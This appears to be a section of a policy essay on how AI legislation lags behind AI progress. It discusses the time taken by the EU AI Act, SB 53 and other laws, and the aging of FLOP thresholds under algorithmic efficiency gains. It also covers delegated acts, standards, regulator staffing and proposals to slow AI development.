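Legislators who try to act before harm occurs face a dilemma that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, they can change its course easily, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Amodei cites this dilemma to explain why Anthropic at first asked only for disclosure laws. By June 2026 he worried that governments' early actions on AI were "at least a year out of step" with its progress.

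### How long recent laws took

| Law | First proposed | Duties begin | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | 4 years 3 months, plus a year |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
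| China's Interim Measures | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months |

About half of the wait for the EU's high-risk rules came after the AI Act became law, including 16 months added by the Digital Omnibus. Slow lawmaking can also help. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, while legislators were still negotiating. If they had finished sooner, they might have passed a law that left out the most important models.

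SB 53 passed quickly partly because California had already spent most of 2024 arguing over SB 1047, and partly because it required little that large developers were not already doing. Chinese government agencies wrote the Measures themselves and did not need a legislative vote. A democratic legislature that wanted to impose costly new duties would probably take longer than either.

### What European experts expected

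*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed experts on European AI governance in mid-2024. It used a Policy Delphi, a multi-round survey meant to bring out disagreements rather than produce a consensus. The researchers invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, companies and EU institutions. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire and 19 answered the second, which covered more specific policy options. Across both rounds, 29 different people took part.

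In the first round, 81 percent of respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, and the rest were neutral. The group was small, about one in seven of those invited, and only two of the first-round respondents came from industry. The result is good evidence that specialists were worried, but it does not measure how far governments lag behind AI.

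One respondent called the idea that regulation lags behind innovation "an old argument and not universally true". On this view, the law states what society expects, and new technologies have to fit it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI supports this because it relies on laws that don't mention AI. When a law prohibits a kind of harm, general wording allows it to still apply as technology changes. General wording helps less when a law has to specify which models it covers, and legislators have mostly done that by setting a threshold in FLOP.

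### How a compute threshold ages

Developers keep finding better algorithms and data, so they need less computation to reach the same capability. If a capability takes C FLOP today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, it will take C/gᵗ FLOP after t years. With a threefold improvement each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. A company could then match a model that California's law covers today with a ninth of the computation, and the law would not apply to the new model. About a month later, the computation needed would fall below the EU's threshold too.

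Threefold a year is a reasonable figure for the past decade but may be too low now. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the computation needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) is about 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

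Other estimates are further apart. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a factor of only 1.6 when the data and the size of the model stay the same. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that favors restraining AI, puts it at about 60. The table shows how each rate would reduce the compute needed for a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

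| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years | Time until it needs less than 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 4.9 years |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 10 times | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 1 year |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's figure leaves out gains from better data, which Ho thinks may account for most of the progress. MIRI's figure tracks the least computation that any model has used to match an existing score. Regulators need to know how little computation someone could use to reproduce a dangerous ability by any method, and this comes closer to measuring that. But MIRI's figure depends on subjective weights and public test scores. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and accepts that one of his earlier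 estimates may have been up to nine times too fast.

The computation that goes into the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. More and more models therefore cross a fixed threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's threshold in the coming months. Bertuzzi had reported in 2025, in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to spare their own companies.

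A FLOP threshold meant to pick out the few most advanced models has to rise as companies buy more chips, while one meant to cover every model with a given dangerous ability has to fall as methods improve. Legislators who want to do both will need a second test besides FLOP.

### Capability gained after training

Legal thresholds also leave out some of what makes a finished model capable. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that they count only the computation used in training. A company can improve a trained model's results without adding to that count by letting it reason for longer, having it produce many answers and choosing the best, or giving it tools and a memory.

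Further training by the developer does count under the American state laws, but a small amount can greatly improve a model. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a finding that, on some tests, teaching models to reason step by step brought as large a gain as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. OpenAI also used less computation to train GPT-5 than the weaker GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model.

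This gap may be easier to manage than it looks. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a model that becomes dangerous only when it uses a great deal of computation to answer requests may have to run on large clusters that governments could already be monitoring. Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first screen and add rules for how companies run their models.

### Rules that can change

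The EU already lets an agency, the Commission, update the threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. In July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief governments on a revision, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported one. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists the review among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April the Commission still had not committed to a change, and in August it began enforcing the rules with a threshold that dates from 2023. An agency with the power to update a threshold may still delay, so a stronger law would set deadlines. SB 1047 would have required annual updates, though at Ho's rate the computation needed for a given capability would still fall tenfold between them.

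A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability in tests, however little compute was used to train it. Such a trigger would not age in the same way, but it depends on good tests. Barnett warns that existing tests often miss important capabilities and that nobody can tell what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Khan adds that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, and that OpenAI's blueprint would have the government develop one with the companies it would be measuring. Duties that must begin before training, such as protecting the model from theft, still need a compute threshold. Test results could then determine which finished models need stricter controls.

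Expiry dates force a review, but they also let a rule lapse when a legislature is deadlocked, so a speed limit might end just as AI was advancing fastest. Expiry dates suit preemption better, because the states would regain their powers if Congress did nothing. Khan warns that if Congress displaced state laws before federal officials had working evaluation methods, neither state nor federal rules would protect anyone in the meantime. Congress could avoid this by delaying preemption until the federal system was running.

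Emergency powers are the fastest remedy. In March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the aircraft's second fatal crash, without waiting for a new law. By then the two crashes had killed 346 people, and China and the EU had already grounded it. Officials also moved quickly to restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026, but they never explained publicly what would make the models safe enough. A statute could keep the speed and reduce the risk of abuse by requiring written reasons for each order and ending the order after a few weeks unless a court extended it.

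Embedded evaluators would let officials learn of changes sooner. METR's review of Anthropic took eleven weeks, whereas an evaluator already working there would follow the same data as it came in. Barnett suggests resident inspectors like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Their reports would speed up regulation only if they went to an agency with the power to act on them.

Legislators can also write lasting goals into law and leave the technical details to standards. Wasi and colleagues take the EU's privacy law as a model. That law sets out what companies must achieve, and many companies have relied on ISO 27001, an international information security standard, to work out how. Standards bodies can update a standard without legislators having to amend the law. Wasi and colleagues accept that the comparison has limits, because ISO 27001 covers how a company manages security, while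 an AI model can behave unpredictably in situations its testers did not try.

Standards can also be late, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules largely because the standards for them were. But the Code of Practice for general-purpose models took a little over nine months to draft and came out three weeks before the duties for those models began.

When Ojanen and colleagues asked what would keep the AI Act from becoming outdated, 84 percent of respondents rated enforcement resources as somewhat or very important. Updating the law through delegated acts came second with 78 percent, while only 55 percent said the same of standards.

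### Regulators' staff and expertise

The EU unit responsible for the new powers over frontier models had 36 people just before those powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding another 38 people to monitor AI companies. That would still leave it well short of the 200 that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted for its compliance and safety units.

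Money is part of the problem. The EU AI Office began with 46.5 million euros, less than half of what Britain's AI Security Institute started with, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. At least two of the office's staff left for the British institute in 2025. But most of the people in its safety unit have technical backgrounds, Agence Europe reports. The office also acted quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

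The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is in a weaker position. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job, and the head of its parent agency took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the center as "tiny". It still had no permanent leader, and its staff were reporting to the White House, which raised doubts about its independence. It had also stopped publishing its research, so its evaluations could give legislators little help in updating the law.

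Congress could make the center more stable. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June to establish the center in law and authorize its funding. Khan estimates that the Obernolte-Trahan draft implies funding of roughly $100 million a year, and expects a shortage of expert staff to limit the center more than a shortage of computing power. At the $400,000 a year that Anthropic offers for some entry-level jobs, the whole sum would pay for 250 people and leave nothing for secure computers. Faster hiring rules would not close the pay gap between the government and AI companies. Recruiting from the companies would bring in the necessary skills, but Khan says it would also require rules on conflicts of interest.

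### Slowing AI to give the law time

Supporters of speed limits can reply that governments could catch up by slowing AI down instead of legislating faster. Halving the speed of development would halve the progress AI makes while a bill goes through the legislature.

A legal limit on the speed of AI development would have to get through the same slow legislature as other laws. A cap on research computing would at least avoid the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, because legislators can set it before they know which harms AI will cause, but they would have to keep adjusting it. Barnett thinks that holding back progress for more than a few months would probably also require restrictions on some AI research, since better methods would otherwise keep making smaller training runs more powerful.

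Barnett argues for acting early mainly because some developments are almost impossible to reverse. A government can lift a limit that turns out to be unnecessary, but it cannot recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. There may also be no clear warning before it is too late. These points support preparing more strongly than they support slowing down at once, and Barnett does not recommend an immediate halt. He wants governments to track AI chips, develop ways to monitor their use, and require companies to report what their models can do. These measures would cost relatively little now and could allow a later limit on the pace of development to take effect sooner.

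The value of a slowdown also depends on what governments could finish during it. Larsen and Dean think a 15 percent cap on research computing could gain about a year. That is roughly how long it took to draft the EU's Code of Practice, or to enact SB 53 and bring it into force, but the AI Act took much longer. A slowdown might also reduce the pressure on legislators to act, since Senator Warner says Congress moves only after a shock. A law that slowed AI development would therefore help lawmaking most if it also funded the regulator and set deadlines for later rules.
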